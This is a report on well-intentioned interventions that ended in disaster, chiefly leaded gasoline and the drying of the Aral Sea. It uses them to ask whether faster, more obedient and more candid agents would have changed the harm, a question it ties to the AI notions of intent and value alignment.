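# Well-intentioned interventions that ended in catastrophe: what went wrong, and what faster or more obedient execution would have changed

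## What counts as a case, and what is asked of each

A case in this report is a large, deliberate change to a natural, social or bodily system that people made for a good purpose, or defended as serving one, and that did great harm. Companies put lead in gasoline to stop engines knocking. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. In the Great Leap Forward, the campaign China's leaders launched in 1958, peasants killed sparrows and planted crops far too densely because the leaders expected larger harvests. Scientists released cane toads in Australia to eat beetles, and aid agencies promoted wells in Bangladesh that drew up arsenic. Doctors gave premature babies too much oxygen and advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts.

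For each case, we ask whether the worst mistakes of the people in charge would have been larger or smaller if their agents had been quick and obedient. The answer is not obvious. Obedient agents carry out a bad plan in full, but they also stop when told to, and some of these plans did part of their damage because subordinates lied about the results.

AI researchers ask the question because a common aim in their field, *intent alignment*, does not correct the principal's own mistakes. The principal is the person or body whose goal somebody else carries out, and intent alignment means building AI that tries to do what its principal wants. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, explained the idea through a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may misread an instruction, or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect, and still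 count as aligned, because the word describes motives, not knowledge or ability. An employer with a disastrous plan can therefore have a perfectly aligned assistant who helps bring the disaster about. The title of Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) suggests the stronger claim that obedient AI may be more dangerous than rebellious AI.

*Value alignment* is the aim of building AI that acts on good values, even where these differ from what its principal wants. A value-aligned machine might refuse a harmful order that an intent-aligned one would try to fulfil. Some writers use "value alignment" for the whole subject. Intent alignment means trying to do what the principal wants, which can differ from what the order literally says. An official who fulfils a quota to the letter while knowing that the minister would hate the result is obedient but not intent-aligned. An intent-aligned assistant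 can still be wrong about what its principal wants. Christiano gives the example of an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. That assistant ought to consider asking first, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be.

### The terms

An *intervention* is a deliberate, large-scale change to a natural, social or bodily system, made to reach a stated goal. The report excludes accidents, such as a tanker running aground, and atrocities in which the harm was intended. Sincerity is hard to establish decades later, so a case qualifies if the intervention was publicly defended as beneficial. The cases therefore include companies that had profits to protect, as well as governments and doctors.

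An *agent* is the person, organisation or machine that carries out the principal's goal. The pairing of principal and agent comes from economics. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies it to AI and gives employers and employees, shareholders and managers, and citizens and their representatives as familiar human examples. In a large organisation, most people are both principals and agents. A county official, for example, is the agent of the province and the principal of the villages. Orders can change at each step down, and so can reports at each step up.

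A *reference class* is a set of past cases that people use to estimate how a similar new case will go. For example, a city planning a tram line might look up how late the last twenty tram lines opened. The disasters above could serve as a reference class for powerful AI used by well-meaning people, but because they are all failures, they cannot show how often well-intentioned interventions fail.

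### Unintended and unanticipated consequences

A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life foresees the disability that follows but does not intend it. The disability is an *unintended* consequence, a result that was not part of the goal, whether or not anyone foresaw it. It is not an *unanticipated* consequence, which is one that the people deciding did not foresee.

The American sociologist Robert Merton traced unanticipated consequences to five sources in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*.

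- **Ignorance.** The people acting lack knowledge that would have changed their forecast. Merton did not treat this as always blameworthy, since finding things out takes time and effort that people need for other purposes.
- **Error.** The people acting misjudge the present situation, draw a wrong inference about the future, choose the wrong course or botch the execution. Merton singled out the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again.
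- **The "imperious immediacy of interest".** Someone wants the intended result so badly that they choose not to look at the others. Rob Norton, who summarises the article in an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, calls this willful ignorance and separates it from the true kind.
- **Basic values.** People do what their values require without asking what will follow. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which produced the wealth that undermined it.
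- **The self-defeating prediction.** A public forecast changes behaviour and so fails to come true. Norton's illustration is the warning that population growth would bring mass starvation, which helped to spur the farm research that raised yields.

The political scientist Frank de Zwart argued in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015) that later writers had conflated Merton's subject, unanticipated consequences, with unintended consequences in general. Using "unintended" for both obscures the harms that planners foresaw and accepted. De Zwart quotes Norton's entry, which opens with effects that are "unanticipated or unintended", as an example. The confusion affects a later example in the entry, the American rule that a drug must be shown to work before it goes on sale. Norton places the rule under Merton's third source and argues that the resulting delays cause deaths. But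 Norton adds that regulators and legislators now foresee this harm and accept it, so it is not unanticipated, whether or not Norton is right about the deaths.

Whose foresight we consider also matters. David Henderson, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, describes a US rule requiring foods that contain sesame to say so on the label. The penalties and the precautions against stray seeds were so demanding that many bakers and several restaurant chains found it cheaper to add sesame to sesame-free products and label them. People with sesame allergies then had a harder time finding safe food. According to Henderson, the regulator's experts had not predicted this, but food producers did almost at once. By the definition above, the consequence was unanticipated because the people deciding did not foresee it, even though they could have learned of it by asking a baker.

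The distinction matters for the question about obedient agents. Earlier and more honest news might have stopped an intervention whose harm nobody in charge foresaw. When the people in charge foresaw the harm and went ahead, they would have learned little from better news, and the missing safeguard was somebody able and willing to refuse.

### Speed, compliance and candour

"Faster, more obedient execution" combines three separate qualities. *Speed* is how much of the intervention gets done in a year, which depends on trucks, money and machines as well as willingness. *Compliance* is how fully agents do what they are told, without delay, refusal or shirking. *Candour* is how truthfully agents report results and doubts to the principal.

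Suppose a health ministry orders a new tonic for every schoolchild, and the tonic makes a fifth of them ill. One district officer doses every child within a week and reports the illnesses. That officer is fast, compliant and candid, and the ministry can stop the programme by the following Monday. A second officer doses every child just as quickly but reports that they are thriving, because that is what the ministry hopes to hear. A third never opens the crates and records the doses as given, so the children stay well but the records are as false as the second officer's. A fourth refuses in writing and explains why, which is fully candid but not at all compliant. A fifth may give double doses to impress the ministry. This is *over-compliance*, which means doing more than was ordered, usually to show loyalty or win favour.

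Economists have a reason to expect that compliance and candour will not always go together. LaCroix explains that a principal and an agent can have the same aims and still get a result the principal does not want, if one knows things the other does not. LaCroix therefore treats mismatched objectives and unequal information as separate ways delegation can fail, and argues that fixing one may not fix the other. The second officer shows how the two interact, since a ministry that rewards good news gets more compliance and less candour from the same people.

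### The arithmetic of speed

The amount of harm that extra speed causes depends on what reveals the harm. The following calculations illustrate this for these cases, using invented numbers and leaving out any benefits of the intervention.

Suppose workers apply an intervention at a rate of *v* units a year, and each unit does harm *h* once. If farmers spray 1,000 new fields a year with a pesticide and each field poisons two people, *v* is 1,000 and *h* is two poisonings. The *detection lag* is the time from the start of the intervention until those able to stop it recognise the harm.

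Suppose first that the lag is a fixed *T* years, perhaps because the poison takes that long to produce symptoms however many people it reaches. Total harm is then *v* × *T* × *h*. With a lag of ten years, farmers who spray 1,000 fields a year poison 1,000 × 10 × 2 = 20,000 people before anyone knows. Doubling the speed to 2,000 fields a year doubles the harm to 40,000 people.

Now suppose that the harm is discovered only after *N* units, because doctors need a certain number of patients before they see a pattern. Total harm is then *N* × *h*, which does not depend on *v*. If discovery takes 5,000 fields, 10,000 people fall ill at either speed, over five years in the slow programme and two and a half in the fast one.

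An irreversible release is different again, because faster execution adds little to the damage. If a released predator does 3,000 units of damage a year for a century, the total is 300,000, and releasing it a year earlier adds 3,000, or one per cent. The damage comes from the animal's breeding, not from the people who released it. A pause before the release could still matter a great deal if somebody used it to find out what the animal eats.

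Obedience helps once the order to stop goes out. If agents take another *S* years to obey it, they add *v* × *S* × *h* to the total. At 1,000 fields a year, a three-year delay poisons another 6,000 people, while a three-month delay poisons another 500.

Fast, obedient execution is safer than slow execution only when the harm is discovered early. Suppose each sprayed field poisons two people. A slow workforce sprays 1,000 fields a year and takes three years to stop once the harm is known, while a fast one sprays 2,000 a year and takes three months. If the harm takes ten years to discover, the slow workforce poisons 26,000 people and the fast one 41,000. If it takes one year, the slow workforce poisons 8,000 and the fast one 5,000. The totals are equal at two and a half years. The fast workforce in this example stops twelve times as quickly as the slow one but sprays only twice as quickly.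 If it had also stopped only twice as quickly, it would have poisoned more people than the slow one however long the harm took to discover.

Honest reports reduce harm by shortening *T*, the detection lag. A workforce that sprays twice as fast does no more harm than before if honest reports halve that lag, and less if they shorten it further. Such reports cannot help until the agents notice a problem.

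Economists have argued over much the same contrast when considering how quickly society should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about a new technology's dangers as time passes, however many industries use it. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made this assumption mostly for simplicity. They also assume that some industries will be unable to switch back if disaster strikes. Their best path is gradual, with most adoption coming late, after enough years without a disaster have made one unlikely. This resembles the fixed *T*.

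Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces it with learning by doing, in which wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to surface. That is closer to the fixed *N*, and it can favour haste. Invented numbers can illustrate Gans's two-period model. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, the harm subtracts 3 per period if it exists, the chance that it exists is 45 per cent, and the second period counts nine tenths as much as the first. The first period then has an expected loss of 0.35. But full adoption reveals whether the harm is real, and the planner continues only if it is not. That option is worth 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.5, which makes full adoption worthwhile. If adoption cannot be reversed, the planner must also bear any harm in the second period, which lowers the expected value by 0.81 and makes full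 adoption a net loss. Gans finds that a partial start can still make sense for a planner who is only mildly pessimistic.

In both models, the planner grows more confident as time passes without bad news. This is reasonable if the planner would have heard about any problems. When the second district officer is in charge of the reports, a lack of bad news is not evidence that things are going well, and a planner who takes it as reassurance will speed up when doing so is most dangerous.

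Slowness can do harm as well as prevent it, and Henderson's essay has an example of each. The sedative thalidomide, which doctors prescribed for morning sickness, left thousands of babies in Europe without some of their limbs. The United States had not approved it when the disaster came to light, because Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing it, had taken her time and turned it down. Congress then tightened the drug laws in 1962, and the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before to 16 in the decade after. Some of the missing drugs would presumably have saved people, but a list of catastrophes that includes thalidomide would still leave out useful drugs that arrived late or never.

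### The questions

Six questions go to every case.

- What was the goal, and whose was it? A company, a party leadership and a hospital ward can each be a principal, and the people harmed usually were not.
- What did people know at the time? The answer separates ignorance from error, and both from a refusal to look.
- Who objected, and did the objection reach anyone able to act on it?
- How did the harm arise? A plan that was harmful as written gets worse with better compliance. A plan that agents distorted on the way down, or lied about on the way up, may not.
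- How long did detection take, and did it depend on the passing of time or on the amount already done?
- Could anyone undo it? Workers can stop spraying a field within a day of the order, but nobody can call back an animal that has been breeding for ten years.

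## Leaded gasoline

For most of the twentieth century, refiners added tetraethyl lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. General Motors (GM) found in December 1921 that the compound worked, and drivers in Dayton, Ohio, could buy the treated fuel fourteen months later. Cars released the lead in their exhaust, and people breathed it in or swallowed it as dust. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several scientists warned GM before the first sale. Filling stations somewhere in the world sold the fuel until 2021.

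### Knock and the additive that stopped it

In a gasoline engine, a piston compresses fuel and air in a cylinder, then a spark ignites the mixture and drives the piston back down. The more the piston compresses the mixture, the more work the engine gets out of each gallon. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, said in a speech printed in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) that cars of the time used only about 5 per cent of the energy in their gasoline. He thought engines with higher compression could improve on that by at least half, but explained that GM could not sell them because they knocked. On a hill, the fuel burned sixty or seventy times too fast, with a hammering sound. Each burst of heat warmed the cylinder walls and made the next knock more likely.

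Kettering's team looked for a fuel additive. Iodine worked at 3 per cent and aniline, a coal-tar chemical, at 2 per cent, but nobody could supply enough of either. The team then went through the elements by atomic weight and found that heavy ones tended to work best. Researchers under Thomas Midgley discovered that tetraethyl lead worked on 9 December 1921, according to *Ethyl*, a history of the product (Kovarik, 2005). One part in 1,300 was enough, and a penny's worth treated a gallon.

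When the new fuel burned, lead fused onto the spark plugs. GM fixed this by adding a bromine compound, which combined with the lead and carried it out of the engine. This made the fuel practical but also sent the lead into the street. Kettering named the product "ethyl", with no mention of lead.

### What GM knew before the first sale

In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the U.S. Public Health Service that leaded fuel would be "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz's 1985 history of the dispute, describes the agency's response. An assistant surgeon general proposed experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, and suggested relying on the industry's data.

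When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger of leaded gasoline, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously but had done no experiments. He still expected the average street to have too little lead for anyone to detect.

Other scientists wrote directly to Midgley and Kettering. Kovarik names Robert Wilson of MIT, Reid Hunt of Harvard, Yandell Henderson of Yale and Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked with the compound for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". Henderson, a physiologist who had studied war gases, turned down an offer to investigate it for GM because the terms gave him too little freedom. At the 1925 conference, he produced correspondence going back to March 1922 and accused the company of dropping the matter once scientists insisted on independence. E. W. Webb, speaking for the company,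 answered that it had commissioned work from the U.S. Bureau of Mines and Columbia University instead.

### The refinery deaths

Sales of leaded gasoline began in Dayton on 1 February 1923. By August about 30 filling stations had a hand pump that mixed the lead compound into the customer's gasoline, and by October 1924 about 17,000 did. Irénée du Pont, whose company made the compound, told his technical director in 1923 to hurry the work "like a war order", because each day saved would put them a day further ahead of competitors.

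Kovarik describes factory workers opening the reaction vessels between stages and squeezing half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots. Deaths at Dayton and at DuPont's plant in New Jersey drew little attention. Standard Oil then had 49 men making tetraethyl lead at its refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. In late October 1924, five of them died and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Newspapers called the substance "looney gas". Midgley, who had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning, blamed careless workers and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters.

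New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline. New York State barred only the lead concentrate mixed into it, so drivers who filled up legally in Syracuse broke the law if they drove into Manhattan. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up in 1924 to market the product, suspended sales on 5 May 1925 after selling about 300 million gallons.

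### The conference of May 1925

Surgeon General Cumming had no power to ban leaded gasoline. Henderson pointed out that federal officials would have had that power over a food. Cumming could only call a conference, and on 20 May 1925 scientists, health officers, trade unionists and company representatives met for a day in Washington.

Everybody accepted that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill, but they disagreed about the danger of the exhaust. Henderson used measurements of carbon monoxide, which made up about one part in 10,000 of the street air, to estimate how much lead a New Yorker would breathe. An engine running on leaded fuel would give off about 1.4 milligrams of lead with each litre of carbon monoxide. In ten hours, a person breathing four to five thousand litres of street air would take in nearly half a litre of carbon monoxide and, by Henderson's estimate, about half a milligram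 of lead. Henderson cited an authority who thought that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.

Joseph Aub of Harvard similarly estimated that if all the country's gasoline contained lead, cars would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead a year. He wanted proof that this was harmless before sales resumed.

Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, said it was possible to control conditions in a factory, but asked how anyone would control them across a whole country. She urged the chemists to find a substitute. In the middle of the First World War, Britain had found a substitute for a solvent used on fighter planes after it killed 12 workers.

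The companies asked for proof of harm instead. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" and said that facts, not fears, should decide its future. Some evidence supported Howard. Detroit's health department had interviewed 170 men who had handled the fuel or the concentrate for an average of 11 months, and had traced no lasting illness to it. Eleven Ohio cities reported no cases. But Henderson doubted that one ordinary doctor in a thousand would recognise mild lead poisoning of this kind. In Danbury, Connecticut, mercury had made hat makers shake too badly to lift a glass of water, and their doctors had not recognised the cause.

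Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist working with the companies, had tested men who used leaded gasoline and, for comparison, men recruited through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody sold the fuel. The comparison group also excreted lead, which could mean that something had gone wrong with the study or that everybody carried lead. Aub said that three years of tests had found none in the excretions of normal people. David Edsall, also of Harvard, attributed the result to a technical error or an overlooked exposure. Kehoe had already spoiled an experiment on guinea pigs by keeping them in a room used to store returned cans of tetraethyl lead, so the untreated animals ended up with about as much lead as the treated ones.

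A draft resolution called for sales to stop until a committee had studied the question. Howard objected "most strenuously", although sales had already stopped. In the compromise, which the U.S. Public Health Service printed, the conference endorsed the company's own decision to pause sales and asked for a publicly funded committee of seven.

### The 1926 report

The committee had about seven months for its study, which the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes. Government doctors examined 252 men, mostly around Dayton and Cincinnati, where some garages had used leaded gasoline since 1923. They compared 77 drivers and 57 garage or filling-station workers who used leaded gasoline with 36 drivers and 21 workers who did not. Another 61 men, from factories full of lead dust, were included to show that the tests could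 detect exposure.

The study was carefully designed for its time. The examining doctors did not know which group a man belonged to, nor did the laboratory staff who looked for damaged blood cells and measured lead in faeces. Investigators also tested dust swept from the garage floors, and found 4.5 milligrams of lead per gram in the Dayton garage that used leaded gasoline, compared with 2.1 in the comparison garage.

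In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if regulations controlled its sale and use. They acknowledged that they had studied few people for a short time and that wider use might create different conditions. Even the slight storage of lead they had seen, they wrote, might eventually cause chronic disease. They asked Congress to fund further study, which they said must not lapse.

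A second conference, which Hamilton attended, adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926. The study reasonably tested whether two years of exposure made working men visibly ill. It could not show the effects of decades of exposure, and it included no children.

The committee also had poor information about public exposure to lead. Reid Hunt, a committee member who had earlier warned GM privately, estimated how much lead people would breathe. He relied on an Ethyl laboratory's finding that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. According to Kovarik, independent researchers in the 1960s found far more lead in city air than Hunt had predicted.

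Congress never funded the follow-up studies. Kehoe wrote that the industry should continue them at its own expense, under Public Health Service supervision, and that is roughly what happened.

### Was it well-intentioned?

The companies could point to a public purpose. Many Americans expected oil to run short, and the President had appointed a committee to look for ways of saving it. Kettering's engines were expected to get more miles from each gallon. A DuPont history written in 1936 gives another motive, preparing for the day when oil ran out, because high-compression engines would be easier to switch to alcohol. The companies could also say that they had stopped sales before the conference met and had resumed them only after a committee of eminent scientists found no grounds for a ban.

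They also expected to make a lot of money. In March 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded gasoline could take 20 per cent of the market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. That does not prove bad faith, since useful products often make money, but their handling of the research casts more doubt on their good faith.

GM paid the Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals and asked it not to issue progress reports. In June 1924 the company got the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Rosner and Markowitz found that two months later the Ethyl company asked for the word "approval" in its contract and got it, which gave it a veto over the federal government's research. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters. The day after the fifth Bayway worker died, the Bureau announced that dangerous amounts of lead were unlikely to build up in the streets.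 Cecil Drinker of Harvard called the report inadequate, and Hamilton complained that the Bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and free of lead dust.

Tetraethyl lead had alternatives. Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that it was the only available material that would do the job, but in 1922 he had published a paper noting that alcohol and benzene reduced knock. Fuel containing 10 to 20 per cent ethanol matched leaded gasoline, and about two dozen countries used ethanol. Howard himself told the conference that 70 per cent of the gasoline sold in Baltimore in 1923 contained benzol, a form of benzene. He was arguing that motorists already used a cumulative poison, and benzol was indeed a dangerous one.

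Ethanol had a better safety record but was harder to supply. At Kettering's figure of 12 billion gallons of gasoline a year, a 10 per cent blend would have needed 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol, while tetraethyl lead, added at one part in 1,300, would have needed about 9 million. The difference in cost was smaller. Ford, GM's competitor, told a committee member that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. The alcohol in each gallon of the blend would then have cost one or two cents, against a penny for the lead, and would have replaced some gasoline as well. GM had a case that lead was easier to supply, but it claimed instead that nothing else worked.

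Leaded gasoline belongs among these cases because its makers defended it as a public good, and some of them probably believed it was. GM had been warned of the dangers but had not done the experiments. That is closer to the refusal to look that Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest" than to ignorance.

### Why nobody could see the harm

Suppose that lead lowers a child's IQ by three points. No parent or doctor would notice, because nobody knows how the child would have done without it. A scientist could find the loss by comparing many exposed children with many unexposed ones, but by the 1930s nearly all American gasoline contained lead, so hardly anyone was left unexposed.

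Kehoe used this difficulty to defend leaded gasoline. He was medical director of the Ethyl company and ran a university laboratory named after Kettering, and for decades his group did most of the research on lead. At the 1925 conference he had promised that the company would stop selling leaded gasoline as soon as anyone showed an actual danger to the public. He then argued that people had always absorbed lead and could get rid of it. He also claimed that lead did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults, and that the public was far below it. His evidence included experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years.

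The argument had two flaws. The threshold was the level at which doctors could see symptoms, so it did little to rule out subtler damage below that level. Kehoe also concluded that lead in the body was natural because he found it in everybody he tested, but all of them lived in an industrial country.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the second mistake while trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, clothing and even his hair kept getting into the samples. Once he learned to keep it out, he realised that earlier scientists had measured contamination and called it the natural level. In 1965 he reported that the air in the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times as much lead as it naturally would.

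Kehoe, who reviewed the paper before publication, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but advised the journal to publish the paper so that others could demolish it. The two men gave opposing evidence to a Senate committee the following year. Patterson lost research funding, and university board members who worked in the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him. Later work on polar ice and seabed sediment supported him by showing that layers from before the industrial revolution held far less lead.

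It was still unclear whether ordinary exposure hurt anyone. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues collected teeth from about 2,500 primary-school children, because teeth, unlike blood, preserve a record of past exposure. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for social background and other differences.

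### The phase-out and the estimates of harm

The first big push to remove lead from gasoline in the United States came from a different pollution problem. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut other exhaust gases by 90 per cent. GM wanted to do this with catalytic converters, but lead ruins them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced limits on lead in 1973, when the average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead. The Ethyl company sued, and in 1974 a panel of judges threw out the limits as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court restored them in 1976, holding that the agency did not have to prove actual harm first.

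By 1986 the American limit was 0.1 grams of lead a gallon, and from 1996 it was illegal to sell leaded fuel for road use. Kovarik reports that the average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The European Union banned most leaded gasoline in 2000, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

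The best-known estimate of the damage comes from *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022). The paper combines national blood surveys with records of leaded-gasoline use and population figures, and applies published findings on how much IQ falls as blood lead rises. It estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 per person.

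This total is an estimate, since nobody tested the same people with and without lead. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the team had to infer earlier children's lead levels from gasoline use. A blood test also cannot show whether lead came from exhaust or from old paint and water pipes, which must account for some of the loss. The total would change if a small dose did more or less harm than the published findings suggest. Half the total would still be more than 400 million points.

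In 2024 the same team applied the method to mental health and estimated that lead had caused 151 million cases of mental disorder in the United States over 75 years. That estimate is less certain because it assumes that the published links between childhood lead exposure and later symptoms are causal, and fewer studies have measured those links than have measured the effect on IQ.

Researchers at the University of Utah, including the geochemist Thure Cerling, measured exposure more directly in a 2026 study by testing hair that Utah families had kept, some of it for about a century. Lead concentrations were roughly 100 times higher before the EPA's founding in 1970 than they are today. The hair came from a small group of people in a region that also had lead smelters, so gasoline does not explain all of the decline. Hair also picks up lead from the air, so it is a better record of the lead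 in people's surroundings than of the lead that reached their brains.

### What speed and compliance would have changed

A faster roll-out would have added fairly little to the harm to the public. If every gallon sold in the United States from 1923 to 1930 had contained lead, the total at Aub's rate of 50,000 tons a year would have been 400,000 tons, about as much as American gasoline contained in two years of the early 1970s. The large doses came later, as driving increased. The discovery depended more on better measurement than on the amount of lead already burnt.

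Haste mattered much more in the factories. DuPont engineers who visited Bayway in September 1924 thought its precautions "grossly inadequate", and a few weeks later men were dying there. A slower start might have saved them. It might also have spared the companies the bans and the conference, because the deaths at Bayway were what alarmed the public. After the manufacturers made their plants safer, leaded gasoline no longer produced victims whom newspapers could photograph.

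More compliant scientists and officials would not have changed the 1920s much either, because the objectors lost anyway. The halt in sales lasted less than a year and New York City's ban a little over three, and the Bureau of Mines had already given Ethyl its veto. Forty years later, compliance would have done harm. If Patterson had gone back to dating rocks when his funding disappeared, somebody else might have made the case against lead, but each year of delay at the peak would have meant another 200,000 tons of it.

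The experts involved were more obedient than candid. Frederick Flinn, who studied the fuel at Columbia with funding from Ethyl, wrote to a government colleague that he was convinced there was some hazard, and asked him to keep the remark confidential. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department advised a workers' health group while consulting for Ethyl, and wrote an unsigned editorial in a public-health journal vouching for the fuel's "complete safety". Honest reports to the companies would have added little to what they had already heard from Kraus and Henderson. Health officers and the public needed to hear the doubts, but they were not the ones the experts were obeying. In 1925, it would have helped most to have an official with the power to keep leaded gasoline off the market until somebody had shown it to be safe.

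A faster phase-out would clearly have done good. Thirteen years passed between the EPA's first limits and the strict standard of 1986, partly because of the lawsuit and partly because old cars stayed on the road. Poorer countries waited much longer. In 1996 the World Bank called for a worldwide phase-out and estimated that health care savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching. Refiners already had the technology, but the phase-out took another 25 years.

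## The drying of the Aral Sea

The Aral Sea is a salt lake in the deserts of Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. In 1960 it was the fourth-largest lake in the world, roughly the size of Ireland. By 2025 it had lost more than nine-tenths of its area because Soviet planners had diverted water from its two rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, to irrigate cotton. Unlike General Motors, which sold leaded gasoline without having done the experiments, the planners calculated that the sea would shrink and went ahead because they valued the cotton more. They were much less prepared for how the dry seabed would affect the people living beside it.

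### The water balance

No river flows out of the Aral Sea. It gains water from the two rivers and from rain and snow, and loses it by evaporation. Because a larger surface loses more water, the lake settles at the size where evaporation equals the water coming in. When the rivers' flow changes, the lake grows or shrinks until the two are equal again.

*Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988), by the American geographer Philip Micklin, reports that between 1926 and 1960 rivers brought the sea 55.2 cubic kilometres (km³) of water a year, rain and snow added 8.2, and evaporation removed 64.1. The yearly shortfall of 0.7 km³ hardly mattered to a sea that held about 1,090 km³.

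The sea covered about 65,780 km² in those years, and evaporation removed a layer of water 97 centimetres deep each year. Rain and snow replaced 12 centimetres, and the rivers had to supply the other 85. At that rate, one cubic kilometre of river water a year can maintain nearly 1,200 km² of sea. An inflow of 55.2 km³ a year maintains about 65,000 km², close to the sea's actual size. From 1970 to 1985 the rivers brought an average of only 16.3 km³ a year, enough for about 19,000 km².

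The sea took time to shrink to a size that its reduced inflow could sustain. Between 1970 and 1985 it lost 33.3 km³ more water each year than it gained, which lowered its level by about 60 centimetres a year. Including the smaller deficits of the 1960s, it lost about 620 km³ in 25 years, more than half of its water.

People had irrigated the basin for some three thousand years, and by 1960 they were using up about 40 km³ a year without measurably reducing the flow into the sea. About half of the 111 km³ that left the mountains each year was naturally lost in the deserts and river deltas. Canals that diverted the spring floods reduced these losses by leaving less water in the deltas to evaporate or feed reeds and trees, so farmers were mostly using water that would never have reached the sea. In the 1960s, the reduced losses could no longer offset the water used for irrigation.

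### Cotton and canals

The idea of using up the rivers is older than the Soviet Union. The Russian Empire conquered most of the basin between the 1860s and the 1880s. In *Pipe Dreams*, Peterson traces the later diversion to nineteenth-century Russian plans, which resembled schemes in the American West, North Africa and Australia. People who thought desert land only needed water to be useful saw a large salt lake in the desert as a waste. Later writers credit the climatologist Aleksandr Voeikov, who died in 1916, with calling the Aral a "useless evaporator". According to Swarthmore College's *Historian Maya Peterson '02 on Cotton Colonialism and the Shrinking Aral Sea*, Russians were predicting long before the late twentieth century that the sea would shrink and eventually disappear.

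The new Soviet government decreed in 1918 that the rivers should irrigate cotton, and by 1937 the country was a net exporter of cotton, according to National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'*. Siegelbaum's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* dates the start of the massive diversions to 1939, when the Great Fergana Canal opened. That year Usman Iusupov, first secretary of the Uzbek Communist Party, told its central committee that it could not be content to let the rivers' water go unused.

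Farmers irrigated about 5 million hectares of the basin in 1960, nearly 6.5 million in 1980 and about 7.6 million in 1987. Cotton production grew mainly because they ploughed new land, and much less because yields rose, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Asia's Environments*. New land needed extra water to fill the pores of the dry soil before crops could use any, and to flush out salt. Engineers let much of the used water drain into desert hollows, where it evaporated.

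The Karakum Canal was the largest single diversion, carrying water from the Amu Darya 1,300 kilometres into the desert of Turkmenistan. It took less than 1 km³ a year in 1956 and more than 14 km³ in 1986. Over those thirty years it took 225 km³ that never reached the sea, equal to about a fifth of the sea's 1960 volume. The builders did not line the canal, so much of the water seeped into the sand or evaporated, according to New Lines Magazine's *Environmental Disaster and Hopeful Revival in Central Asia*.

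In the early 1980s, only about 60 per cent of the water that canals took from the basin's rivers was used effectively in the fields. No other Soviet region had a worse record. But better canals alone could not have saved the sea. Raising that share to 80 per cent would have cut withdrawals from 120 km³ a year to 90. The sea would have gained less than the full 30 km³, because some of the leaked water had already been draining back into the rivers. It needed about that much just to stay at its 1987 size. Micklin also expected most of any saving to go to new fields, because the region's population was growing by 2.7 per cent a year.

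### What the planners expected

The planners of the 1950s and 1960s predicted that irrigation would substantially shrink the sea. Some experts justified this by comparing what a cubic metre of water could earn on a field with what it earned in the sea, counting only benefits that were easy to price, such as fish. Irrigation earned far more, and some concluded that reducing the Aral to a pool of brine was desirable as well as inevitable.

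According to *The Aral Sea* (Micklin, Aladin and colleagues, 2020), fishery experts could see by the 1950s that the water would become too salty for most native species. They began stocking the sea with animals that could tolerate more salt.

Even newspaper readers could have known that the sea was drying up. In October 1968 *Pravda*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, reported that the sea had fallen by a metre and a half between 1960 and 1965, and that fishermen were catching 7,000 tonnes less fish a year. The article, which Peterson quotes, forecast a drop of up to 14 metres by 2000, after which the Aral "would basically no longer exist". The sea had fallen 12.9 metres by 1987.

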